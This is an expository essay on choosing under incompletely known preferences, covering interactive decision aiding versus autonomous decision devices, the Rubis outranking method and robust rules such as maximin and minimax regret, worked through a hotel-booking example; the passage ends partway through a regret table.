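# Choosing a best option when nobody can be asked: interactive decision aiding and automated decision devices

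## Choosing with and without someone to ask

Decision theory studies how a person should choose among courses of action, given what the person believes and wants. In decision aiding, a branch of operations research (the mathematical study of planning and the use of resources), an analyst or a computer program helps someone choose. Both fields need an account of what the person wants. This account is nearly always incomplete, because people have limited patience for questions, meet options they never thought about, and have no opinion on some pairs of options.

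When a decision maker's preferences are only partly known, how to choose depends a good deal on whether anyone can be asked for more information. The decision maker is the person or body whose preferences the choice should serve, even if another person or a machine makes the selection. Interactive decision aiding is a procedure that can ask the decision maker questions about those preferences, called queries, and revise its recommendation after each answer. An example is a website that shows a customer five telephones and waits for her to pick one. A decision device is a procedure that selects an option and carries it out when nobody is available to consult, such as a program that buys a customer a telephone while she is asleep.

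*Automated decision-making* (2022) distinguishes humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Roughly, the first take part in each decision, the second watch and can step in, and the third do neither. A decision device leaves humans out of the loop only at the moment of choice, because people built it and usually gave it at least a few preferences to work from.

### Options, criteria and utility

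An option is something the decision maker can choose, and a criterion is an aspect of the options that matters to the decision maker. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a woman choosing which vegetables to plant in her garden. She compares them by taste (in four grades), the number of meals she would enjoy from them, and the price of planting them. Ouerdane (2022), in *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions*, compares four hotels by stars, commute time, cost and whether they have a restaurant.

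Comparing options by dominance requires almost no knowledge of the decision maker, less than any other comparison. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In Ouerdane's hotel example, one hotel has two stars, a restaurant, a 20-minute commute and a price of $50. Another has four stars, no restaurant, a 35-minute commute and a price of $120. The cheaper hotel is better on three of the four criteria but does not dominate, because a traveller who cared only about comfort would choose the other one. If the cheaper hotel also had four stars, it would dominate, and nobody would need to ask the traveller which of the two they preferred.

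Dominance rarely identifies a best option, so one needs preferences. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the relation "at least as good as". The decision maker strictly prefers x to y if, for her, x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and the two are incomparable if neither is. A preference relation is complete when no pair is incomparable. It is transitive when x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.

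A utility function gives every option a number, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when she could have afforded 5 apples and 2 oranges. A utility function must then give the bundle she took the higher number. The number need not measure any feeling. If her preferences are complete and transitive, some utility function fits them all.

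Numbers of this sort convey only an order. Pigozzi and colleagues point out that any transformation that kept the order would do as well. The gap between 40 and 60 therefore cannot be read as twice the gap between 40 and 50 unless the decision maker can compare differences. She must be able to judge, for example, that going from an expensive hotel to a middling one is worth as much to her as going from the middling one to a cheap one. Any method that adds up scores assumes such judgements, but they are easy to overlook because the scores can be added without them.

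Ignorance about the decision maker also differs from ignorance about the world. When the consequences of an act are uncertain, the standard method is to calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible consequence by its probability and adding up the products. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish this problem from choices among options whose properties are all known, where the difficulty lies in the user's preferences. Booking software, for example, can have the exact price and location of every hotel but no data on how much its user would pay for a shorter walk.

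One way to represent ignorance about a decision maker's preferences is to keep every candidate utility, meaning every utility function consistent with what she has said so far. Each answer she gives rules out some candidates, and if all the remaining ones rank a pair of options the same way, nobody has to ask her about that pair. In a small example from Cailloux and Destercke, options have scores on three criteria, and the decision maker has said only that she prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If the analyst assumes that a criterion on which two options tie doesn't affect how they compare, both first scores can be changed from 0 to 3. It follows that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), though she never said so. This inference is only as good as the analyst's assumption. Whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2) remains open, because the candidates disagree about that pair.

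### Indifferent, unasked or undecided

Suppose a traveller's recorded statements do not rank two hotels. She may be indifferent, having compared them and found them equally good. She may have an unelicited preference, which is a clear favourite that nobody asked about. Or her preference may be absent, meaning that she has no settled view and would have none if asked.

Indifference and absent preference are easy to confuse, because in both cases the traveller declines to name a favourite. The small improvement test separates them. Suppose a person cannot say whether she prefers 3 apples with 4 oranges or 1 apple with 7 oranges, the pair used in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The test adds one orange to the first bundle. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer the first bundle, since it is better than one she considered equal to the second. If she still cannot say which she prefers,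 she was never indifferent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* calls such a pair incommensurable, and treats incommensurability as a relation among options rather than among the objectives behind them. A traveller may therefore rank every hotel she meets even though price and closeness are very different objectives.

An unelicited preference and an absent one look the same in the record. Cailloux and Destercke describe the difference as one between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence, and they show that it changes what one may infer. Suppose an analyst learns that a is a maximal element among a, b and c, meaning that the decision maker strictly prefers neither b nor c to it. If she has a strict ranking and the analyst doesn't know part of it, then a must be better than both b and c. If her preferences have real gaps, the analyst may conclude only that neither is better than a. The difference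 also matters when deciding whether to ask again, because an unelicited preference can still be elicited.

How often people lack preferences is partly a question of fact. Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as real only if it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented, and they collect experiments in which people's answers fail that test. In one, by Amos Tversky and colleagues, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 subjects who simply chose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. The experimenters inferred from this figure which programme each subject favoured, and only 12% favoured the complete clean-up. The two methods should give the same ranking,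 but for many people they evidently did not, and random wavering would not produce a shift this large in a predicted direction.

One can resist the conclusion by defining preference more narrowly. Some psychologists study only what people choose under one fixed format, and Cailloux and Destercke grant that completeness may well hold there. An old defence of completeness, reported in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), is that "people, in the end, make choices", but this fact shows only that a choice occurred. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, already discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness. *Constructive Decision Theory* separates a theory that describes tastes from a theory that characterises consistent choice. Completeness is much more plausible in the second, but somebody who wants to act on another person's behalf needs to know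 that person's tastes.

### One step or several

*RUBIS* (Bisdorff, Meyer and Roubens, 2007) distinguishes choice problems that must be solved in a single step from those that allow several. In a single-step problem, the recommendation must always name one option. When several steps are allowed, the recommendation is provisional. It should contain every option that could still turn out best given the information so far, and further exchanges with the decision maker narrow it down. Such a shortlist is called a recommendation set.

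Bernard Roy, whose work from 1968 onward shaped the European school of decision aiding, set two conflicting demands for a good shortlist. Every option left off needs a reason that the decision maker can accept, which tends to lengthen the list. The list should also be as short as possible, since the aim is to end up with one option. The process need not continue until one option remains, and Bisdorff and colleagues are content to let the decision maker choose from a short list herself.

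Bisdorff and colleagues' own method, Rubis, is for problems with several steps, and it handles gaps accordingly. It gives each statement of the form "x is at least as good as y" a credibility between −1 and +1, where zero means the process has neither accepted nor rejected the statement. They describe the zero as a temporary delay, which a later stage may resolve. A one-step problem has no later stage, so any gap present at the start remains when the choice is due.

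People, too, may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls decisional inescapability. A person who chooses in mid-deliberation can still draw on whatever she has worked out so far, including things she has told nobody, whereas a decision device has only the information somebody put into it. That may be a great deal, since a one-step choice can follow a long interview, but any gaps left when the interview ends will remain.

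### The fourth move

Classical decision theory allows three moves when choosing between two options a and b: take a, take b, or flip a coin. The coin is for pairs where neither option is better, and Savage treated the two options in every such pair as equivalent. Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, lets an agent acting for a user make a fourth move, deferring the decision and asking the user again.

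Sauro explains why the classical theory could do without incomparability. Suppose a diner is offered two dishes, pipi cruschi and stigghiola, and has heard of neither. Asked whether she likes them equally, she would probably reply that she has no way of knowing. But if she is starving and has to order, she will not mind tossing a coin, just as she would not mind if she knew both dishes and liked them equally. A theory that aims only to justify behaviour at the moment of choice therefore loses nothing by merging the two cases. Once she can defer the choice, the two cases can lead to different behaviour, because not knowing the dishes gives her a reason to ask the waiter about them, whereas if she liked them equally she could still toss a coin. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to measure this difference by counting a pair as incomparable for someone who would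 pay a small price to postpone the decision.

The practical case for deferring is even stronger. Sauro describes Alice, who is shopping for a smartphone on eBay with a software agent. She can rank operating systems, colours and brands separately, but she cannot say that one attribute always comes before another. She would take the worst brand with her favourite operating system over the middle brand with her second favourite. But she would also take the best brand with her second-favourite system over the middle brand with her favourite. An agent that accepts only a complete ranking would make her compare nearly all the offers herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. An agent that can defer may use her rough preferences to discard most of the offers and let her look closely at the rest.

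A device that cannot defer to the user cannot get another answer, so it has to pick a single telephone using the rough preferences that were enough to shorten Alice's list. Those preferences may not contain a reason to pick one telephone over another. The device also lacks any knowledge of the particular situation that nobody formalised in advance, which Sauro notes a user can still apply when making the final pick. For example, a traveller who saw two hotels side by side might remember that a friend lives next door to one of them, which no list of criteria would have covered. A user who sees three absurd suggestions will also realise that she described her wishes badly, but if the device buys the telephone for her, she finds out only when it arrives.

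Deferring to the user still has drawbacks. Offers expire while she thinks, and she may have delegated the purchase precisely because she did not want to hear about it again. If the remaining options would all suit her about equally well, she loses little when deferring is ruled out. She loses most when the options differ widely in value and her recorded preferences don't show which are better.

### The adviser and the spacecraft

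Sauro's agent goes back to the user for an answer, but a human adviser can do more. The literature on qualitative decision theory, a line of AI research on how to decide from rough and general statements instead of exact numbers, gives the example of a man who visits a financial planner. He is restless at work, more timid about financial risk than he used to be, and uneasy about his health. These concerns lead him to set a goal of retiring at 60. The planner works out what that would involve, and he dislikes every scenario. She asks why he chose 60, and the choice turns out to be arbitrary. He has much better reasons for keeping his salary and benefits. She also mentions that many people who retire early are dissatisfied with it. He decides to put the question off for five years or more and resolves to get more pleasure out of his work in the meantime.

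A decision device given the instruction "retire at 60" would have started the paperwork. Part of the trouble is that the client had cared about his salary all along and hadn't said so. But he seems to have had no settled view on retirement age when he walked in, and the view he left with was partly a product of the conversation. It would therefore be a stretch to say that the planner uncovered a hidden ranking of retirement ages. She gave him some facts and got him to examine his own reasons, without compelling or brainwashing him.

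At the other extreme is an autonomous spacecraft exploring the solar system, which has to frame and make decisions that its designers did not foresee. (Pigozzi and colleagues likewise count Mars rovers among the systems that need models of preference.) The designers could not rank the options in advance, but they can leave general guidelines for the craft to apply to the situations it meets. People do something similar when they move to an unfamiliar town. Their habits about which shop to visit and which brand to buy no longer apply because the shops and stock are different, but a general preference for a short drive over a low price still gives them a starting point.

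So the spacecraft needs some of the planner's skill in getting from a vague general statement to a particular choice, but it has no client to correct it. The planner's client could object whenever she misunderstood him, and she could start again from his objection. If a device working alone misreads a guideline, the next step of its reasoning builds on the misreading.

### Four hotels

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A traveller has asked a piece of software to book her a room for tonight. She is on a flight and can't be reached, and the software must book one of four hotels before she lands. Each hotel has a score out of 100 for low price and another for closeness to where she has to be in the morning. Higher is better on both.

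| Hotel | Low price | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 45 |
| C | 100 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 90 |

The utility of a hotel to the traveller is a weighted sum of its scores:

utility = w × (low price) + (1 − w) × (closeness)

The weight w is the share of her concern that goes to price. If w were 1, she would care only about price, and if it were 0, only about closeness. If w were 0.6, hotel B would be worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60. She never told the software what w is, so it could be any number from 0 to 1, and each value gives one candidate utility.

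The software cannot use dominance to rule out any hotel on the scores alone. From best to worst, the hotels rank C, B, A, D on low price and D, A, B, C on closeness, which is the reverse order. In any pair, the hotel that is better on price is worse on closeness, so no hotel dominates another.

The example simplifies the software's problem in some ways. The scores are accurate, the formula is right, ten points of low price are worth the same to the traveller anywhere on the scale, and only w is missing. There are two possible reasons why w is missing. The traveller may know how much extra she would pay to be nearer, in which case w has a definite value that the software does not have. Or she may never have formed a view, in which case the range from 0 to 1 describes a gap in her preferences that a phone call to the aircraft might not have closed.

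There are four main views of what to do when the software cannot ask anyone. Analysts in the decision-aiding tradition hold that people partly form their preferences through dialogue, so a device with nobody to talk to cannot do an adviser's job. Others accept that nobody can be asked and look for a guarantee about the chosen hotel that holds for every w the assumptions allow. Researchers on preference elicitation, including Viappiani in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, want agents that act for people to have a formal model of their preferences and a way to elicit them, ideally by asking only the few questions that could change the choice. Critics of completeness, such as the economists Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler, hold that a rational traveller need not have a ranking of all four hotels, so there may be no true w to find.

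## Decision aiding as a dialogue that shapes preferences

In the hotel example, the software lacked one number, the traveller's weight w. Bernard Roy, Alexis Tsoukiàs and others in the European school of decision aiding doubt that such a number usually exists in advance. They hold that people partly form their preferences through dialogue, and conclude that a recommendation is valid only if the decision maker helped produce it, understands it and accepts it.

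### Why the decision maker has to take part

Tsoukiàs (2003), in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, explains the constructive position with the example of a patient who has several uncertain diagnoses and possible treatments. A normative analyst gives each diagnosis a probability and each outcome a utility, then picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. If the patient's answers break the theory's axioms, the patient has to change the answers. A descriptive analyst finds out how other people decided in similar cases and applies their strategy. A prescriptive analyst looks for a rule that fits this patient's own statements, including any gaps and inconsistencies. These three analysts assume that the problem is to choose a treatment. A constructive analyst doesn't, because somebody may have missed a diagnosis, or a long holiday might do the patient more good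 than any treatment. The analyst and the patient therefore have to work out the problem and its solution together.

This argument owes a lot to Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide inside organisations. According to Tsoukiàs, Simon thought that classical theory rested on three false assumptions: that decision makers know their problem well, that they can always state it as a matter of efficiency, and that they have the information and resources to solve it. Real decision makers have only a rough idea of the problem, often want a compromise, and run out of time. An analyst who accepts their first description without question may solve the wrong problem. For example, an exact value of w is little use to a traveller who would have realised, after a minute's conversation, that she wanted to sleep near the airport.

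Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it. Tsoukiàs notes that people give very different answers about the same two options depending on whether the question describes gains or losses. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 was given the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. The wording should have made little difference if people already had a settled ranking of the options.

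This result, like the one with the polluted beach, shows that the way a question is put affects the answer. It doesn't show that a long dialogue gives people better preferences. That is plausible, because somebody who sees both descriptions side by side has to work out which of her reactions she endorses. But both experiments compared separate groups, so the subjects had no such conflict to resolve.

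The European school also points out that no way of asking about preferences is neutral. If an analyst asks whether somebody would like classical music or jazz, the question leaves out silence. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias, in *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, give the example of asking how much more a person would pay for a safer device. This assumes that money can make up for danger, which the person may not believe. Since some influence is unavoidable, the school wants the decision maker to see and agree to the assumptions as the work goes on.

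### What the two sides agree at each stage

*Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues* (Tsoukiàs) describes four products of the decision aiding process, each of which the analyst works out with the decision maker.

The first is a representation of the problem situation. It lists the people involved, what each has at stake, and the resources each will commit. To draw it up, the analyst asks why the situation is a problem, who decides, and who will bear the consequences. The answers also clear up misunderstandings about the analyst's role.

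The next step is a problem formulation, which contains the possible actions, the points of view from which to judge them, and a statement of what to do with those actions. With job candidates, the task might be to pick one, rank them all, or sort them into those to accept, reject or interview. Tsoukiàs's earlier paper describes a client who wants to buy buses. The analyst could formulate the problem as choosing a supplier, one offer, or a combination of offers. Choosing a supplier encourages the client to think about a long-term relationship. Choosing one offer assumes that all the buses will come from the same firm, and only choosing a combination allows the client to split the order. Later calculations, however good, can't select an action that the formulation left out.

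The evaluation model contains the options, their attributes and scales, the criteria, any uncertainties, and a rule for combining them. To check whether an attribute matters, the analyst can describe two imaginary options that differ only in that attribute and ask whether the difference would settle the choice. Statements about importance need checking too. Suppose the traveller says that price matters more than closeness, and the analyst sets w at 0.6. This weight implies that she would accept a hotel 10 points worse on price only if it were at least 15 points better on closeness. She may well reject that exchange when she sees it.

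The final recommendation translates the model's result back into ordinary language. The analyst must be sure that the model is formally correct. The decision maker must be confident that it represents her preferences and understand it well enough to use its conclusions. Tsoukiàs argues that the other people involved in the decision must also accept the result, or nobody will carry it out.

The stages don't have to follow a fixed order, and the process can stop early. Sometimes a frank conversation about the problem situation is enough for the decision maker to choose for herself.

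### The Rubis method, step by step

Rubis is a method for the later stages of this process. Bisdorff and colleagues assume that the decision maker has already approved the scores, weights and thresholds. They then compare the options in pairs, as Roy did in his ELECTRE methods. Option x outranks option y if a large enough weighted majority of criteria supports the statement "x is at least as good as y" and no criterion vetoes it.

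Their first example has five options and five criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 0.2, and higher scores are better.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| b | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| c | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| d | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| e | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

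Each criterion gets a vote on whether x outranks y. The vote is +1 if x is ahead, level, or behind by less than 0.1; −1 if x is behind by 0.2 or more; and 0 in between. The weighted sum of the votes is the credibility that x outranks y. If x is behind by 0.8 or more on any criterion, a strong veto sets the credibility to −1 whatever the other votes. If x is behind by at least 0.6 but less than 0.8, a weak veto caps the credibility at 0, the value for an undetermined statement.

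Option c is behind b by 0.11 on criterion 1, which gives a vote of 0. It is ahead on criteria 2, 3 and 5, for three votes of +1, and behind by 0.42 on criterion 4, for a vote of −1. The votes add up to 2, and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. There is no veto, so the credibility that c outranks b is 0.4. Option a is behind c by 0.94 on criterion 5, which is a strong veto, so the credibility that a outranks c is −1.

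Bisdorff and colleagues give the following credibilities that the option in the row outranks the option in the column:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| d | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| e | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The next step is to look for a kernel, a set of options in which no member outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by at least one member. Here {b} and {c} are both kernels, because b and c each outrank all the other options. The set {b, c} is not a kernel, because b and c outrank each other.

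To choose between the two, Bisdorff and colleagues calculate how credible it is that each option is in or out of the kernel. An option is out if some member outranks it, and this reason is only as credible as the less credible of its two parts, that the member belongs in the kernel and that it outranks the option. For {c}, option c is in with credibility 0.4, and b, d and e are out with credibility 0.4. Option a is out with credibility only 0.2, because c outranks it with credibility 0.2. The average of these five figures, called the determinateness, is (0.2 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.36.

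For {b}, the weak point is c. The credibility that b outranks c is 0.2, so c can't be out with any more credibility than that. And since c outranks b, the case for having b in depends on c being out. All five figures come to 0.2, and so does their average. The method therefore recommends {c}. (The printed credibilities don't apply the weak veto consistently. On criterion 5, b is 0.66 behind c, which should bring the credibility that b outranks c down to 0. In that case {b} would not be a kernel at all, and the method would still recommend {c}.)

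### Five principles for a shortlist

The recommendation in this example contains one option, but recommendations often contain several. Bisdorff and colleagues set out five principles for recommendations. The first two are Roy's demands from the previous section: a good reason for each option left out, and as short a list as possible.

Their third principle is that each step should refine the previous recommendation efficiently and give the decision maker something new to consider. Suppose a outranks b, and b outranks a long series of options d, e, f, ..., none of which a outranks. The list {a, b} is short, and its omissions are justified because b outranks every option left out. But a decision maker will notice that a outranks b and pick a, although nothing shows that a is at least as good as d, e or f. Bisdorff and colleagues prefer the much longer list {a, d, e, f, ...} because the comparisons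 between a and the other options in it are unresolved.

The fourth principle is that a set should not serve equally well as a list of options to choose and as a list of options to eliminate. This can happen when an option outranks all the others and they all outrank it. The fifth is to recommend the most credible of the sets that pass the other tests, which is how {c} won.

The recommendation can be a set of options because another round of discussion is meant to follow. Working in rounds allows more care in discarding options. It also saves money, as Meyer and Bisdorff (2007) point out in *Exploitation of a bipolar-valued outranking relation*, because nobody has to pay to evaluate every option on every criterion at the start. An employer, for example, can narrow down the applicants on paper and interview only those who remain.

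### When preferences go round in a circle

Majorities of criteria can produce cycles. Suppose three equally important criteria rank three options, from best to worst, in the orders abc, bca and cab. Then a is better than b on two of the three criteria, b is better than c on two, and c is better than a on two. If the gaps are large enough to count but too small for a veto, a outranks b, b outranks c, and c outranks a.

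Classical theorists regard cyclic preferences as irrational, because somebody who would always pay to swap an option for one she prefers could go on paying forever. Tsoukiàs replies that this depends on what "prefers" means. If it means that there are more reasons for one option than for the other, a cycle reflects how the reasons are distributed, and the analyst can use it to decide what to examine next. This is a fair defence of a cycle partway through a discussion, but it is much less help to somebody who has to choose while the cycle remains.

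If a outranks b, b outranks c and c outranks a, the cycle has no kernel. A single option is not enough, because a, for example, does not outrank c and so gives no reason to leave c out. In any set of two, one option outranks the other, which a kernel does not allow. In a cycle of four, every second option can be chosen, but in a cycle with an odd number of options this always puts two neighbours together. Bisdorff and colleagues use a theorem from 1953 which implies that if there is no kernel, the comparisons contain an odd cycle with no shortcuts across it.

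In ELECTRE I, Roy dealt with cycles by treating their members as tied, although they may compare quite differently with options outside the cycle. In the later ELECTRE IS, analysts remove some of the less reliable comparisons until no cycle is left. Bisdorff and colleagues keep all the comparisons. They add a new item that stands for the whole cycle and inherits its members' outranking relations with the other options, and then search again for a kernel. They call the result, which may include whole cycles as well as single options, a hyperkernel, and prove that at least one always exists.

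In their second example, a, b and d form a cycle. The ordinary kernel {a, c} has a determinateness of 0.2, while the hyperkernel made up of the cycle and e has 0.5, so the method recommends a, b, d and e. This removes only one of the five options, but it still helps an analyst, who can now ask the decision maker about the cycle and about b and e, where the credibility is exactly 0.

Bisdorff and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 random problems with 20 options each. Of these, 73.5% had no troublesome odd cycles, and in nearly 98% a desktop computer dealt with the cycles in under a second. The method is therefore practical to run, but they leave for future work the question of whether it helps people make better choices.

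### When nobody reads the shortlist

If price and closeness have equal weight and the thresholds are those of the first Rubis example, read as points out of 100, only one of the four hotels outranks another. Hotel B outranks A because it is 20 points better on price and only 5 points worse on closeness. In every other comparison, the two criteria cancel out or there is a veto, so the kernel is {B, C, D}. An analyst could now ask the traveller how she feels about a cheap room far from her meeting, but the software has to book one of the three, and the method gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

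The European school can answer this in part. Tsoukiàs's prescriptive approach is for cases where the decision maker has incomplete preferences and no time to improve them, but the analyst must recommend something immediately. The analyst then settles for a rule that fits what the decision maker has said and is valid only locally. The decision maker is still there, however, to say whether the recommendation suits her.

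The dialogue can also take place in advance. Tsoukiàs insists that the approach depends on how the process was conducted, and that a constructive analyst may end up using an ordinary optimisation algorithm. The traveller could therefore spend an hour with an analyst before her flight, agree on the criteria and a formula, and authorise the software to apply it. She would have accepted the rule without seeing the hotel it picks. This hardly matters for a weekly trip to the same city, but it matters much more in a new situation, where the rule may leave out something she would have noticed.

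Ouerdane and colleagues consider a robot on a mission in a remote area, where information may be missing and goals may need revising. They want such a machine to be able to explain its actions, and they propose representing the reasons for and against each option as explicit arguments. An explanation would help the traveller correct the rule before her next trip, but it comes too late for tonight's booking, so it can't replace her acceptance of the recommendation.

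### Does the dialogue steer people?

Critics can object that if questions shape preferences, as the school's own evidence suggests, an analyst can lead a decision maker towards a conclusion, and her acceptance may show only that she was persuaded. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give some support to this worry when they point out that analysts tend to see every problem as the kind they know how to solve. They cite a case in which analysts, who had thought only of money, designed an optimal scheme of money rewards for workers. The workers rejected it and there was conflict, but rewarding them with free time satisfied everyone.

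The best reply to the critics is that the workers in that case were able to reject the scheme. Avoiding dialogue doesn't avoid the influence, because somebody who writes a rule for a device also has to choose which options and criteria to include, and the person who might have objected is no longer involved. An analyst can make acceptance more meaningful by asking the same thing in two ways, or by showing the decision maker what her answers imply, as with the exchange between price and closeness. Still, a skilful persuader could pass these checks, and the school has no test that fully separates helping somebody form a preference from giving her one.

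Another worry is that people who work with a machine will simply defer to it. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) reviews experiments on this. In one, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, either on their own or with a recommendation from a machine learning system. Overall, the two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the system alone. But when the system's recommendation was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none.

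In another experiment, researchers gave doctors advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person, though all of it came from people. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI. Yet bad advice made their diagnoses worse whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they hadn't first formed their own view, rather than out of special respect for machines.

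People can also trust algorithms too little. In forecasting experiments that Barot describes, participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to reject it in favour of human forecasts, even though these had up to twice its error rate.

A defender of decision aiding can say that these people received a finished answer, whereas a decision maker who helped build the model has something to judge the answer against. Barot's explanation for the doctors' behaviour fits this reply, but the experiments did not test it. They do show that adding a person at the end of an automated procedure is a poor substitute for the dialogue.

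### Who is responsible when the advice runs by itself

Tsoukiàs (2020), in *Social Responsibility of Algorithms*, distinguishes a decision, which irreversibly commits resources, from a recommendation, which leaves the commitment to someone else. In practice the distinction often disappears, because people rarely contest automated recommendations. Barot describes a December 2023 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German company, supplied to banks. A bank employee formally made each decision, but the employees relied on the score systematically, and the court ruled that the scoring itself was a fully automated decision.

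Bellenguez and colleagues ask who bears responsibility as this becomes common. They give a reasonably clear answer when there is one analyst and one decision maker. The analyst is responsible for the model, and the decision maker is responsible for applying it, since she knows the exceptions. For example, a manager who plans delivery routes by hand rarely finds the shortest route, and the slack gives the drivers some time to rest or talk to each other. An algorithm that minimises distance removes this slack. The analyst may not know that it was useful, but the manager can hear the drivers' complaints and change the plan.

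This arrangement works less well when many managers use the same software. The analyst can't talk to all of them, and some haven't been hired yet, so a pilot group has to represent the rest. Trade-offs that each manager used to make on the spot now have to go into the program in advance. Bellenguez and colleagues also expect "ethical deskilling": experienced managers gradually lose the habit of looking for problems the software doesn't show, and new managers never acquire it. They base this on what is known about automation and professional skill, and do not measure it.

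Public services such as navigation apps make things harder still, because a driver who follows a suggested short cut has no professional experience of traffic planning and may not think she is deciding anything important. Thousands of cars taking the same short cut can ruin a quiet street, even though each one does little harm. The analysts who wrote the app have technical training but no political mandate to decide which neighbourhoods should put up with traffic. At a summer school in 2023, participants spent several hours trying to design a more ethical navigation tool. They considered keeping cars away from schools, collecting less personal data and discouraging travel altogether, but they disagreed about which values mattered most, and therefore about the technical choices.

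Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes diluted among analysts, users and society, and that the limits have to be set collectively. They also claim that once a process is automatic, massive and blindly used, "there is no more ethics". This is too strong if it means that nobody can be held to account. In the 2020 paper, Tsoukiàs himself gives the example of aircraft autopilots, where airlines are liable for the aircraft they fly and a chain of certification and training keeps that liability clear. He also stresses that automating a decision is itself a choice, so one can always ask who made it, why, and who pays for it.

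Unlike a navigation app, an airline's autopilot is used by trained pilots for a narrow set of approved tasks. The hotel software is closer to the autopilot in that its task is narrow enough for somebody to accept liability in advance. The traveller could agree to bear the cost of a disappointing room within limits she has approved, and the supplier could accept liability for any booking outside those limits. This would settle who pays for a mistake, but the software would still have to choose between B, C and D.

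## What a device can guarantee without asking

Robust optimisation is the study of choices that turn out acceptably whatever value an unknown quantity takes. Given hotel software that cannot talk to the traveller, researchers in this field would ask how badly its booking could turn out for her. The software doesn't know her weight w, but it may still be able to prove that her room will be worth at least a certain amount to her, or that no other hotel would have been better by more than a certain amount. Different guarantees lead to different hotels, and each depends on assumptions about her preferences.

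The utility of each hotel depends on w as follows:

| Hotel | Utility | If w = 0 (only closeness counts) | If w = 1 (only price counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 45 + 25w | 45 | 70 |
| C | 20 + 80w | 20 | 100 |
| D | 90 − 80w | 90 | 10 |

### Maximal and potentially optimal options

An option is maximal if no single other option beats it under every candidate utility. It is potentially optimal if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one candidate utility. Every potentially optimal option is maximal, but some maximal options are not potentially optimal.

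Hotel A is one of these. B beats it when w is above 0.2, C when w is above 0.375, and D when w is below 0.5. None of the three beats it for every w, so A is maximal. But at least one of C and D always beats it, because every w is above 0.375 or below 0.5. A comes closest to being best when w is 3/7, where it is 5.7 points behind B and D.

Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, give two tests for potential optimality and treat them as equivalent. One compares an option with each rival separately, while the other compares it with all the rivals together. Hotel A passes the first test and fails the second, so passing the first shows only that an option is maximal, not that it is potentially optimal.

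The software may not be justified in ruling A out, even though tossing a coin between C and D would beat A on average whatever w is. The coin toss would average 55 on price and 55 on closeness, 5 points more than A on each. But the traveller gets only one hotel. If she cares only about closeness and the coin lands on C, her room is worth 20 points to her, whereas A would have been worth 50.

### The best worst case and the smallest possible loss

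The maximin rule judges each option by the lowest utility it could have, and selects the option for which this is highest:

maximin: choose x to maximise min over w of u(x, w)

The lowest utilities are 50 for A, 45 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The software books A, which guarantees the traveller a room worth at least 50 points. This guarantee does not account for the other options. If she cares only about price, C would have been worth 100.

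Another rule looks at how much the traveller could lose by not having the best hotel. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of an option x under one candidate utility, and then its maximum regret over all of them:

R(x, w) = max over y of u(y, w) − u(x, w)

MR(x) = max over w of R(x, w)

We can imagine an opponent who sees which hotel the software has booked and then picks the w that makes the booking look worst. The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest MR(x). In the hotel example, the largest loss is always at w = 0, where D is the best hotel, or at w = 1, where C is best.

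| Hotel | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 50 |
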